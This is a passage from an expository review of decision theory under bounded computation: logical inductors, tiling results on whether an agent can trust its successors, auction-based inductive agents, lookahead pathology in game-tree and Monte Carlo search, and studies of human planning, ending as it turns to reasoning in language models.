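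Each of these theorems describes what happens over an infinite sequence of sentences as the days go on forever. None of them applies to a single sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on finitely many days. It could therefore set absurd prices for the first million days and still satisfy every theorem above, so the theorems guarantee nothing to the woman who has to decide before the 8:40 train.

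The paper describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It has to simulate ever more traders, and its known rates of convergence are poor. It also doesn't select which computations to run, so it provides no way to estimate the value of a computation.

A program can compute the daily prices but not the final prices they approach. Provable sentences end at $1 and refutable ones at $0, so a program that could compute the final prices to within 10 cents could separate the two kinds, which no program can do for all of arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) find a similar conflict more generally in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. Several natural ways of giving probabilities to arithmetical sentences produce values that arithmetic cannot define, and the most natural weaker version produces values that arithmetic can define but no program can compute.

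### Simple programs that consult their own predictions

Garrabrant has also described very short programs that query a logical inductor about their own output before choosing left or right. Each program makes a new choice every day.

The simplest such program goes left if the inductor assigns a probability below 50 percent to its going left, and right otherwise. For this program, "I will go left today" is equivalent to the self-referring sentence with a threshold of 50 cents, so the price of "I will go left today" converges to 50 cents. To any efficient observer, the program seems to toss a fair coin. If its threshold is 30 percent instead, it seems to toss a biased coin that comes up left 30 percent of the time.

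A program can use this method to act unpredictably without a source of randomness. The program may still go left many times in a row, and anyone who can compute the inductor's price precisely can predict what it will do. The method would not help the man in Damascus escape an appointment book that is always right.

The other programs try to win a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. One compares its probability of winning if it goes left with its probability of winning if it goes right, and picks the direction with the higher probability. This program may go right forever. Whenever it goes right, bets that left would win or lose are cancelled and the traders get their money back, so a rich trader can keep betting that left always loses without ever losing money. The five-and-ten agent was stuck for a similar reason.

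The looser version of the chicken rule prevents this. If the program gives itself less than a 1 percent chance of taking a side, it takes that side. Otherwise, it takes the side that seems more likely to win. If the price of "I will go left" stayed below 1 cent, the program would go left every day and buyers would profit without limit. Because the program keeps trying both sides, it learns that left always wins.

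The last program estimates what it probably did, given that it won, and then chooses each side with the estimated probability. It explores in the same way as the previous program. If the probability of left is q, the program wins with probability q + (1 − q)/2, so the probability of left given a win is 2q/(1 + q). The estimate is about the choice the program is making now, so q must already equal 2q/(1 + q). Only q = 0 and q = 1 satisfy this equation, and exploration rules out 0, leaving q = 1. The program therefore doesn't improve gradually, as it would if it started at 50 percent and applied the formula repeatedly to get 67, 80 and 89 percent.

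| Rule | What the program ends up doing |
|---|---|
| Go left if the probability of left is below 50 percent | Behaves like a fair coin |
| Go left if the probability of left is below 30 percent | Behaves like a coin that favours right |
| Take the side more likely to win | May go right forever |
| The same, but try any side with a probability below 1 percent | Goes left about 99 percent of the time |
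| Copy what it probably did if it won, with the same exploration | Goes left about 99 percent of the time |

Exploration does little harm in this game, because a program that goes left 99 percent of the time wins 99.5 percent of its games. It would do far more harm if going right were fatal.

A program that explores less as it learns can fail if its exploration threshold shrinks in a simple way. Suppose the threshold on day n is 1/n. On days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, one trader bets that left would lose, and another keeps the price of "I will go left" just above the threshold, so the program doesn't explore. The second trader's shares turn out to be worthless, but if it buys one each time, it pays about 10 cents, then 1 cent, then 0.1 cents, and loses only about 11 cents in total. The program can go right on all those days and never learn that the first trader is wrong. To prevent this, the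 program has to explore infinitely often within every set of days that a fast program can pick out. It can do so while exploring on a smaller and smaller share of all days.

### A limited form of tiling

These programs make one choice at a time. An agent with a plan also has to compare its own later choices with those another decision procedure would make. Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted tiling result for an agent that uses a logical inductor to make such comparisons.

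The agent picks 0 or 1 at every step, and a known formula gives the utility of each endless sequence of actions. Early actions nearly settle this utility, so Eisenstat rescales it at each step to keep later actions significant. The agent compares the expected utility of taking 0 now with that of taking 1 now, choosing for itself afterward in either case, and takes the action with the higher value. A competing program, B, quickly produces a fixed list of actions, and the agent has to consider whether to let B act for it for a while.

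Eisenstat assumes that the agent learns to give "I will make my own choice" the same expected utility as the particular action it will in fact choose. This has to hold even for pasts in which the last c actions were different, where c is some fixed number, and the agent must learn it at a rate that a fast program can bound. The proof then extends the agent's trust one step at a time:

1. The agent values its own choice as highly as the action it will choose, by assumption.
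2. It chooses the action with the higher expected utility, so that action is at least as good as B's. The agent therefore expects no gain from letting B act once.
3. Now suppose it expects no gain from letting B act for k steps. After those k steps, its later self would compare its own choice with B's next action, and would expect no gain from B either.
4. The agent's present expectation matches what it expects its later self to expect. It therefore expects no gain from letting B act for k + 1 steps.

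The same argument applies repeatedly, up to the bound set by c. Each step holds only up to an error that disappears in the limit, so the agent's expected gain from B eventually shrinks to zero or becomes negative.

The assumption fails if the environment punishes whatever the agent does. Suppose the environment simulates the agent, gives 0 for the action the agent will choose, and gives 1 for the other. The agent knows that its choice will earn 0, but it can't tell which action it will choose, so each particular action seems worth ½. Like the man in the Death in Damascus problem, the agent has a reason to want some other way of choosing.

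### Why the result doesn't extend far

The third step works only if the later self remembers that B was in control. Suppose an agent keeps an exact record of its last ten actions and assumes that it behaved normally before then. After B has acted for twelve steps, the later self attributes the first two to itself and so evaluates a false history. The present self can't rely on that judgement, so it can trust its later self only over about as many steps as the record covers.

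B also has to act without observing the world. A rival that reads a timetable, or looks at the inductor's future prices, may take actions that the agent can't compute in advance, and the proof needs the agent to fill in those actions one by one. The result therefore only covers an agent trusting itself over rivals that it could simulate completely, but a bounded planner most needs to trust a later self or successor when it can't simulate them completely.

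An agent also gets no feedback about actions it doesn't take. Eisenstat's agent partly avoids this problem because it knows the formula for utility and can work out what another action would have earned. This lets it take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. But the formula depends only on actions, not on anyone's predictions of them, so in Newcomb's problem the agent takes both boxes. Without the formula, it would have trouble learning what happens when it rewrites its own program, because it may never have done so.

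The last obstacle is that small doubts about oneself compound over a long plan. Imagine a swimmer who is sure that anyone who keeps swimming will reach an island, but slightly doubts that she will keep going. Reaching the island is worth 1, staying ashore 0.5 and drowning 0. If she gives herself a 99 percent chance of completing each stage, her chance of arriving is 90 percent with ten stages but only 37 percent with 100. She should therefore attempt the ten-stage swim but stay ashore if it takes 100, even though the longer swim would be well worth it if she could trust herself to keep going.

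In the tiling argument, the island also moves away. To trust itself for longer as time goes on, the agent must satisfy more and more approximate equalities. If the nth equality took 2ⁿ days to become accurate, only nine would be accurate by day 1,000. The fixed number c avoids this problem by keeping the island in place.

### Which computations to learn from

Even an agent that trusts its later beliefs may not want its later self to act on them. Suppose a reliable predictor will ask the agent for $100 if a distant binary digit of π is 0. If the digit is 1, the predictor will give the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been 0. Before computing the digit, the agent should want to pay if asked, because this policy is worth $450 on average. Once it has computed the digit and found a 0, paying only loses it $100.

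In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the computation, the agent gives weight in its choices to worlds where the digit is 1, and afterwards it ignores them. It therefore has a reason to bind its later self, as it would if the predictor had tossed a coin. With a coin, the agent could choose a policy using fixed probabilities from before the toss, but for a digit it needs probabilities that don't already include the result of the calculation.

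Benson-Tilsen calls such a set of probabilities a thin prior. It would contain only a fixed set of logical facts, and refining it would not add more. It would also have to contain enough information about the consequences of policies for the agent to choose between them. The agent could then treat the result of a computation as an observation, and choose in advance how to respond to each possible result. One policy might be to compute a route and follow it, and another to compute the digit and pay whatever it turns out to be.

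A logical inductor is not a thin prior, because its traders learn logical facts as they trade. The price of a claim about a distant digit of π starts near 50 cents and later moves close to $0 or $1. After that, there is no sensible answer to what probabilities the inductor would have assigned if the digit had been different.

Benson-Tilsen also considers a "small" prior, a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide which computations to run next. Those computations determine what it does afterward. This agent would probably keep its way of deciding, but in a rather trivial sense, because it would only carry out what seemed best at one early moment.

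No one in that discussion solves the problem, and Benson-Tilsen suggests that it may be the wrong problem, since a good thin prior might depend partly on human judgement. One commenter raises a different worry about logical inductors, that some traders might predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. The inductor would trust itself in the limit, but an observer could still have good reason to distrust it at any finite time.

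### Choosing by auction

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take another approach, which never asks what an untaken option would have paid. A bounded rational inductive agent tests hypotheses that promise rewards and follows those that keep their promises. In each round, it picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward, and the agent states its own estimate of what it will get. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

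1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose an agent has two options. The first is worth 0.5. The second is worth 1 if the agent's program picks the first, and 0 if it picks the second. A reasoner that always knew what its options were worth could not choose between them consistently. If it were going to pick the first, it would know that the second was worth 1 and would switch, which would make the second worth 0.

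A bounded rational inductive agent handles the offer easily. It can reject the hypothesis "take the first option and get 0.5" only finitely many times, because the first option always gives 0.5. After that, its estimate is at least 0.5. Since it may not overestimate on average, it must earn 0.5, which it can do only by taking the first option almost every time. The other option would have given 1 in each of those rounds, but an agent that tried to collect that 1 would get 0.

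The same reasoning gives Savage's bettor some guidance. If the bettor repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and the value of a remote binary digit of π, and can't predict such digits, it learns to take the 0.6 without having to compute any of them. It may choose badly for a long time first, because this theory also gives guarantees only in the limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some money, and in every round it bids the reward it predicts it will earn, up to the amount it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action and keeps the reward. Suppose a hypothesis starts with 2 units and always predicts 0.9 but earns only 0.4. It loses 0.5 each time it wins, so after three wins it has 0.5 left and can't make the same bid again. A hypothesis that earns the rewards it predicts never runs out of money.

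The auctioneer gives out small allowances so that every hypothesis gets further chances. In round n, for example, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n·i²). Each hypothesis's allowances then add up without limit over time, but the total given out per round shrinks towards zero. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the allowances add up to about 12.3, which limits the agent's average overestimate to about 0.012 per round.

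The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if it covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit, it generally can't run within that limit itself. Its own way of choosing is therefore not among the hypotheses it tests.

These agents learn to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, because the hypothesis that doing so earns a million turns out to be correct. Two of them can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But they can equally well learn other patterns, as long as each agent gets at least what it could guarantee for itself, so the theory doesn't predict which pattern will emerge.

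Its main limitation for planning is that each agent tries to maximise only the reward of its present decision. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 today and leads to 0 tomorrow, while another gives 0.4 today and leads to 1 tomorrow. The agent learns to take the first, although the second gives more than twice as much reward in total.

### Selling a whole plan

The auction could be extended to sell plans instead of single actions. A bidder should then be able to buy a whole sequence of actions together with the reward it produces. If bidders still bought each action separately, an outsider could disrupt a long plan by bidding slightly more for one essential step, and the agent would begin many plans but finish few.

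If the owner of a plan doesn't have to sell it to someone who later offers more, a rich bidder can buy a long series of actions cheaply and use the steady income to keep better bidders out. If the owner does have to sell, the auction has what researchers call the hyena problem.

Suppose a plan pays 15 if a fair coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails. The plan is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder will pay up to 10 for it. The coin lands on the second day, and the reward comes on the third. A late bidder, the hyena, waits to see how the coin lands. It offers just over 10 if the coin lands heads, which forces the first bidder to sell, and nothing if it lands tails.

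| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan pays | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| The first bidder receives | about 10 | 5 | about 7.5 |
| The hyena gains | about 5 | 0 | about 2.5 |

Sensible bidders who expect this will pay no more than about 7.5, so a different plan that is certain to yield 8 wins the auction, and the agent loses 2 on average. Even if everyone's forecasts are perfectly accurate, the agent chooses the worse plan because part of the better plan's reward goes to a bidder that did nothing to get it started.

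Bidding less doesn't protect the first bidder if the hyena only has to beat the original price. With a bid of 7.5, the first bidder would receive about 7.5 after heads and 5 after tails, or 6.25 on average. If it then bid 6.25, it would receive even less. The bid would keep falling towards 5, the plan's worst-case payoff.

The first bidder could avoid the loss by raising its price to 15 after heads. Competition among several hyenas would also push the price up towards 15. But if bidders adjust their own prices, each must follow every event that might change the value of its plan, rather than needing only an average. A separate prediction market could supply this information, but its traders would need an incentive to study the events that matter for decisions. If its designers tied it too closely to the auction, it might again provide no good information about actions the agent never takes.

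### Recent work on trusting a successor

Research since 2025 has mostly tried to weaken the assumptions behind tiling. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, put actions that modify the agent in a separate class and assumed that they always work and have known effects. In *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes his next paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The new paper gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which is more realistic because even an ordinary action like crossing a road could damage the agent. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the paper to Garrabrant's suggestion that the theorems might improve if copies of an agent in different situations could communicate.

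James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) continues the work on proof-based agents. It considers a robot that should take a chocolate and accept only good successors. The robot fails if it has to give one proof of fixed length that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. Payor suggests instead proving a general rule for handling each new successor as it appears.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to combine tiling with bounded rational inductive agents. It starts from the theorem of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. That theorem requires the agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. The paper replaces this knowledge with learning, and allows the agent to be somewhat wrong about how well its separate choices will fit together. This error is added to the final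 result, whereas an error in a simulated world can grow with every step. According to the new theorems, the agent's average gain from modifying itself falls to zero over many rounds.

These theorems need further conditions, and there is no sign that anyone has refereed the proofs. One condition is that the agent's present choice should not be evidence about its later one. The following values show why:

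| | Later self picks X | Later self picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Choose B now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better whatever the later self does. But if the agent expects to pick Y after choosing A, and X after choosing B, then A seems worth 0.2 and B seems worth 0.8. The work offers two ways to do without this condition. The agent can settle for a weaker kind of optimality, or commit itself to exploring, which brings back the risk of trying a fatal option.

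Demski argues in *Seeking Collaborators* that self-trust is the bottleneck in preventing harmful self-modification. The general question of when one boundedly rational learning process should come to trust another, which is on the *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a research training programme, is still open. Eisenstat's result covers only rivals with a fixed list of actions, over a fixed number of steps. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether their agents could have beliefs as coherent as a logical inductor's, and whether the theory can help build better practical systems. For a planner with a deadline, the most important missing result is a bound on how long any of these agents must learn before it can rely on its predictions of itself.

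## Search experiments in which looking further ahead made play worse

A chess program has limited time to move, so guarantees about what it would eventually learn are of little use. It searches a few moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches and picks a move. To test this method, researchers can build games in which they know the right move and count how often a program finds it at each search depth. In some of these games, searching further ahead makes the chosen move worse on average, an effect called lookahead pathology.

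### How minimax search spreads mistakes

Most programs for two-player board games use minimax search, in which the program is called Max and its opponent Min. The program lists Max's moves, Min's replies to each, and so on down to a fixed depth. It can rarely follow every line to the end of the game, so it scores the positions at that depth with an evaluation function, a quick estimate such as the difference between the two sides' pieces. It then works back up, giving each position where Max moves next the highest score among the positions that can follow it, and each position where Min moves next the lowest. Finally, it picks the move with the highest score.

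The scores at the bottom are guesses, but the program treats them as correct. Suppose every position is really either a win or a loss for Max, each player has two moves per turn, and the evaluation function misjudges each bottom position with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. One level up, Max is to move, and there are three cases:

- Both moves lose. The search wrongly calls the position a win if it misjudges either move, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
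- Both moves win. The search wrongly calls the position a loss only if it misjudges both, which has a probability of 0.1² = 0.01.
- One move wins and the other loses. The search wrongly calls the position a loss if it misjudges the winning move and judges the other correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

A single mistake can make a lost position look won, because the program takes the highest score. The optimizer's curse has the same source.

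The average error depends on how common each case is. Suppose each bottom position independently has a 38.2 percent chance of being a win for Max, which gives the player about to move the same chance of winning at every level. Then one level up, both moves lose in 38.2 percent of positions, both win in 14.6 percent, and one wins and the other loses in 47.2 percent. The search misjudges 11.7 percent of these positions on average, compared with 10 percent at the bottom.

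At the next level up, Min is to move and needs only one position that is lost for Max. If both of Min's moves lead to such positions, the search goes wrong only if it misjudges both, which has a probability of 0.19², or about 0.04. If both lead to positions that Max wins, the search goes wrong if it misjudges either one. It misjudges about 7 percent of the positions Max wins, so the probability of error is about 0.14. If Min has one move of each kind, the probability is about 0.18. The average error after two levels of search is 14.1 percent, which is higher than that of the evaluation function alone.

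Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, includes a calculation of this kind that he first published in 1980. When errors are rare, each level of search multiplies the error rate by a factor that depends on the number of moves per turn:

| Moves per turn | Factor per level of search |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 40 | 2.82 |

With 20 moves per turn, an error rate of 0.1 percent would grow to about 1.3 percent after three levels. Beal had hoped to explain why search works and found the result disappointing.

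### Pearl's game and a close relative

A less reliable score need not lead to a worse move, because the program only has to rank its moves correctly. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), the computer scientist Dana Nau therefore studied the moves themselves, using endless artificial games in which, wherever the choice matters, m moves are right and n are wrong. He proved that as the search gets deeper, the probability of a right move approaches m/(m + n), the same as choosing at random. This holds for almost every evaluation function with independent errors, and for all but finitely many pairs of m and n. The deeper the program searches, the more likely it is that all its moves get the same score, which forces it to pick one at random.

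Nau then found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had devised to study the efficiency of search programs. The board is a grid with a random 1 or 0 in each square. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The other cuts what is left in half horizontally and throws one half away. They take turns until one square remains, and whoever moved last wins if that square contains a 1. An obvious evaluation function is the number of 1s still on the board.

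Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often a program would find the winning move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. He gave each square a 38.2 percent chance of containing a 1, because at any other figure one player would be almost certain to win a long game. He also simulated a variant called an incremental game, which has the same board, moves and evaluation function but fills the squares differently. Every possible move gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a square contains a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Nearby positions share most of these values, so a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, whereas in Pearl's game the two halves of a board are independent.

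The table gives the program's chance of finding the winning move with 14 moves left to play.

| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that searches 12 moves ahead plays no better than one that picks its moves by coin toss. If it searches 13 moves ahead, it plays perfectly, because only one move then remains and it can tell from the number of 1s who will win. Each extra move of lookahead doubles the number of positions, so a bounded planner may run out of time while it is still in the range of depths where searching further makes play worse.

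Nau's results show that deeper search can make play worse even when the evaluation function becomes more accurate near the end of the game. Some of his readers had suggested that this improvement is why deeper search works in real games. In Pearl's game, a program that looks one move ahead finds the winning move 60 percent of the time with 14 moves left and 90 percent of the time with four left. The deeper searches used much better information and still chose worse moves. According to Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Pearl later calculated that in one class of games, deeper search helps only if the evaluation error falls by more than half with each extra move of search.

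In the same paper, Nau tested the effect of having more moves to choose from each turn, simulating 3,200 games for each setting. With six moves left and two choices per turn, accuracy in Pearl's game rose from 80.9 percent when the program looked one move ahead to 83.3 percent when it looked four ahead. With six choices per turn, it fell from 61.9 to 56.5 percent. In the incremental game, looking further ahead helped even with six choices per turn, raising accuracy from 98.5 to 99.9 percent.

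### Why chess programs gain from deeper search

Chess programs play much better when they search deeply, although Beal's first calculation predicts that they should play terribly, because a chess player often has 30 or more legal moves. *Computer Chess and Search* describes a playoff victory by the program Belle as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. Nau noted that the most successful programs used fast but less accurate evaluation functions so that they could search deeper.

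Similarity between nearby positions can explain much of the difference. Suppose the evaluation function is wrong 10 percent of the time, as before, but all the positions a player can soon reach have the same true value. If all of them are lost for Max, the search misjudges 19 percent of positions one level up and about 3.6 percent (0.19²) two levels up. If all of them are won, the figures are 1 percent and about 2 percent. If the two cases are equally common, the average error after two levels is 2.8 percent, compared with 14.1 percent when the values were independent. A mistake that remains after Max's turn usually disappears on Min's turn, because Min has other moves that lead to the same result.

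Nearby positions in a real game can't always have the same value, because then no move would matter. Beal's 1982 model therefore assumes that all moves lead to the same result in some fraction of positions, and that the other results are random. With 16 moves per turn, search reduces errors once this fraction is above about 0.3.

Beal compared the model with complete data for the chess endgame of king and pawn against king. With the pawn on the edge of the board, all the moves led to the same result in 17,773 of about 20,600 positions, whereas a random arrangement would have produced about 5,000. The fraction in his model must be between 0.7 and 0.8, depending on where the pawn is, to match such data. In a game with 16 moves per turn, if the fraction were 0.7, each level of search would multiply the error rate by only 0.14. However, the endgame is a tiny part of chess, and Beal still assumed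 that the evaluation function's mistakes were independent.

Nau reports that Pearl found another factor. When Pearl made some lines of play in his games end early at random, the pathology disappeared. Chess has many such early endings, and a program that finds one can use the actual result instead of an estimate.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought the competing explanations together using simulated games and experiments on real ones. They concluded that looking further ahead harms play most when players have many moves per turn, nearby positions have little similarity, and the evaluation function can give only a few different scores. Having few scores matters because it produces ties. If the only scores are good and bad, a program choosing among 30 moves may score them all the same.

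The experiments covered two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game Kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles in a frame. Nau and colleagues found pathology in all three games and judged it more common than people had thought. This is consistent with the success of chess programs, because a program can lose accuracy by searching deeper in certain positions and still gain over a whole game.

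Changing how a program combines its scores can also help. Nau tried a rule that treats the scores as probabilities of winning. If Max has two moves with a 0.4 chance each, minimax gives the position 0.4, but Nau's rule gives it 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, because only one of the moves has to work. This removed the pathology in Pearl's game. But in a tournament of 3,200 games, a player using the rule won only slightly more often than one using minimax. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (2018) describes a version of minimax designed to minimise error, and reports that it played better than ordinary minimax in Kalah where pathology was common.

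### Finding a path on a map

Looking further ahead can also lead to worse moves when there is no opponent. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko studied a program that guides a character across maps from a commercial computer game. Such programs have little time to plan; one game company allowed 1 to 3 milliseconds for all its characters together.

The program examines every square within d steps of the character. For each square at the edge of this area, it adds the distance from the character and the estimated distance to the goal. The estimates ignore obstacles at first. The character walks to the edge square with the lowest total, and the program searches again. When a search shows that the estimate for the character's starting square was too low, the program raises it, which eventually gets the character out of dead ends.

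Luštrek and Bulitko ran this program on 1,000 problems, with values of d from 1 to 10. In 92.8 percent of the problems, raising d by one made the route longer at least once. But each problem had nine chances to show such an increase, and any extra distance counted, however small. On average, only about 2.4 of the nine increases in d made the route longer, and the rest shortened it or left it unchanged. By this measure, a problem can count as pathological even if deeper lookahead usually helps. *Search Pathology of 8 Puzzle* (2007) likewise reports that programs of this kind usually get better results from searching deeper but sometimes get worse ones.

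The maps themselves were not the main cause. When Luštrek and Bulitko tested individual squares without letting the program revise its estimates, one more step of lookahead at some depth replaced a right move with a wrong one on only 3.9 percent of them. To compare more fairly with complete journeys, they averaged the errors over 485 random squares per problem, the number a character typically visited. Some pathology then appeared in 16.9 percent of problems, still far below the share for those journeys.

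Much of the remaining difference came from how often the program searched. With a lookahead of ten steps, the character walked all ten before the program searched again, while with a lookahead of one, the program searched after every step. When the program searched after every step at all depths, the share of problems in which deeper lookahead lengthened the route fell from 92.8 to 39.8 percent. The original comparison had therefore mixed the effect of looking further with the effect of replanning less often.

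Revising the estimates also helped short searches more than longer ones. Luštrek and Bulitko let characters travel as before, but judged the program by the moves it would have chosen with its original estimates. The share of problems in which its error rate rose at some search depth fell from 93.7 to 70.4 percent.

They also suspected that the problem came partly from optimistic estimates, meaning ones that are too low. The edge square with the lowest total is often one whose estimate is much too low, and a deeper search has more edge squares whose estimates could be wrong. If the estimates were too high instead, the square with the lowest total would tend to have one of the most accurate estimates. Earlier studies disagree about whether pessimistic estimates help. In the 8-puzzle, they prevented pathology, but in small artificial problems, optimistic estimates prevented it as long as they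 were consistent with one another.

### More simulations, worse moves

The search algorithm UCT, used in the rover and Go experiments above, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It scores each position by the average result of all the searches that have passed through it, instead of passing the highest or lowest score up the tree. Given unlimited time, UCT finds the best move. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether searching longer could still make its choices worse when time is limited.

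The experimenters built games in which every position is a win for one of the two players. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses it with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. Every move from a losing position leaves the player losing. At γ = 0 no move is a mistake, and at γ = 1 a winning player has exactly one correct move every turn. The computer creates a position only when the search reaches it, so the games can be enormous and the experimenters still know which moves are correct.

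Averaging can fail in a game with γ = 1 and two moves per turn, even if the program scores every position correctly, as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one, so their scores differ by 1. One level deeper, all the positions after the right move are won, but so are half of those after the wrong move. The difference is now ½, and it halves again at every level. The deeper levels also contain the most positions, so they count most in the average. If the program searches evenly, the average scores of the two moves differ by 0.43 after three levels and by only about 0.01 after ten. A slight error or an unfinished last level can then hide the better move. Minimax would avoid this problem because, with perfect evaluations, it always passes the correct score back up the tree.

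Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that at γ = 1, UCT becomes pathological even with perfect evaluations if its exploration setting is high enough. This setting determines how evenly UCT divides its searches among the moves. The theorem requires an extreme value, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions when evaluations lie between 0 and 1.

In their experiments, much lower values were enough. They generated 500 games for each setting and let UCT search for between 10 and 100,000 rounds. To make the mistakes realistic, they drew the evaluations from the chess program Stockfish's scores for won and lost positions. At γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the number of moves per turn, the exploration setting or the source of the evaluations. At γ = 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per turn and a lot of exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. They measured its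 size as the accuracy after a longer search divided by the accuracy after 10 rounds, and plotted this ratio for each setting without giving an overall figure. In some cases, UCT chose well after examining about 100 positions and worse after 10,000.

These results only partly fit the three causes Nau and colleagues identified. A high critical rate agrees with their account, because it means neighbouring positions often have different values. But Nguyen and Ramanujan found pathology with an evaluation function that could give many different scores, so pathology doesn't require a coarse function. The search method matters too. Minimax also became pathological in their games, especially when γ was 0.7 or more, while UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's game.

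They also measured critical rates in chess, using deep Stockfish searches in place of the unknown true values. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. But a real game moves between forgiving and unforgiving positions, whereas γ stays the same throughout each of their games. They left open whether UCT becomes pathological outside artificial games.

### From constructed games to other decisions

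Constructed games are well suited to finding causes. Pearl's game and the incremental game differ only in how Nau filled the board, so he could attribute the opposite results to the similarity between nearby positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan could change the critical rate while holding everything else fixed. In chess, by contrast, several of these factors change from one position to the next, and nobody knows the true value of most positions.

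The same control makes these games a poor guide to how common the effect is. Half the games in an experiment may be pathological only because the experimenter chose a high critical rate for half of them. The chess endgames and modified Kalah show that the effect isn't confined to invented games, but they are not a random sample of the decisions planners face. Even on realistic maps, the effect appeared in anywhere from 3.9 percent of squares to 92.8 percent of journeys, depending on what the researchers counted and how often the program replanned.

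Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that anyone using UCT first plot its performance on their own problem against the amount of search. If the curve rises and then falls, its peak shows how much search to allow.

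## Experiments with people and language models

Nguyen and Ramanujan could decide exactly how long their program searched, and they knew which moves were right. Researchers who study people usually have neither advantage, because they cannot see a person think and many everyday choices have no agreed right answer. Language models write out their reasoning, which makes its length easy to measure. But when a model reasons for a long time and gets the answer wrong, the length may have caused the mistake, or a hard question may have caused both.

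### People who analysed their reasons

In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste several strawberry jams and rate them. Some first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings agreed with those of trained tasters much less than the other students' ratings did. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons chose college courses that matched expert opinion less well.

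Wilson and Schooler proposed that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to the wrong criteria, which they then use to choose. If they are right, the students resemble the agent that trusts a test too much. The students had to think in one particular way, so the experiments do not show that taking more time makes choices worse. Also, enjoying a jam that experts dislike is not clearly a mistake.

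### Watching people plan

According to a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, researchers mostly infer how people plan several steps ahead by fitting computer models to their choices. A few experiments make the planning itself visible. In one that Callaway and colleagues published in 2022, participants chose a route through a branching map with hidden gains and losses, and paid a fee each time they uncovered one. Because the researchers knew the fee, they could calculate the best policy for choosing what to uncover and when to stop.

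The participants came fairly close to the best policy, but they departed from it in systematic ways, perhaps because of mental limits that the model left out. They adapted their planning to the kind of map they faced, and no single rule of thumb explained what they did. Uncovering a number is observation rather than deliberation, so the experiment is informative about deliberation only if people explore possibilities in their heads much as they explore the map. When people think, nobody tells them how much effort each thought will take.

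Other experiments show how people save effort when planning. In one task that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, the best route ran through large losses that led to larger gains. People considered several branches but tended to drop those that looked unpromising, which can make them miss the best route in such a task. In another task, participants traced a path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen and earned more for larger disks. They planned several steps ahead, and preferred to look less far ahead or replan less often rather than calculate less precisely. Simulating a plan step by step also appears to be slow, which is one reason to save effort. In brain recordings, each state took about 0.8 seconds, so a person could simulate only about 75 states a minute.

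People also seem to think longer where it helps more. One study of more than 12 million online chess games used the program Stockfish to estimate, for each position, how much better a move a player would find with a deep search than with a shallow one. Players spent more time on positions where this benefit was larger, as though they had a rough sense of the value of computation, and stronger players did so more consistently.

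Thinking time is misleading as evidence of whether more thinking helps. If players sensibly think longest in the positions where it is easiest to go wrong, long thinking could be correlated with bad moves even if every extra minute helps.

### Reasoning that lowers accuracy

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. Many recent models generate long reasoning before answering, and this reasoning serves as their deliberation.

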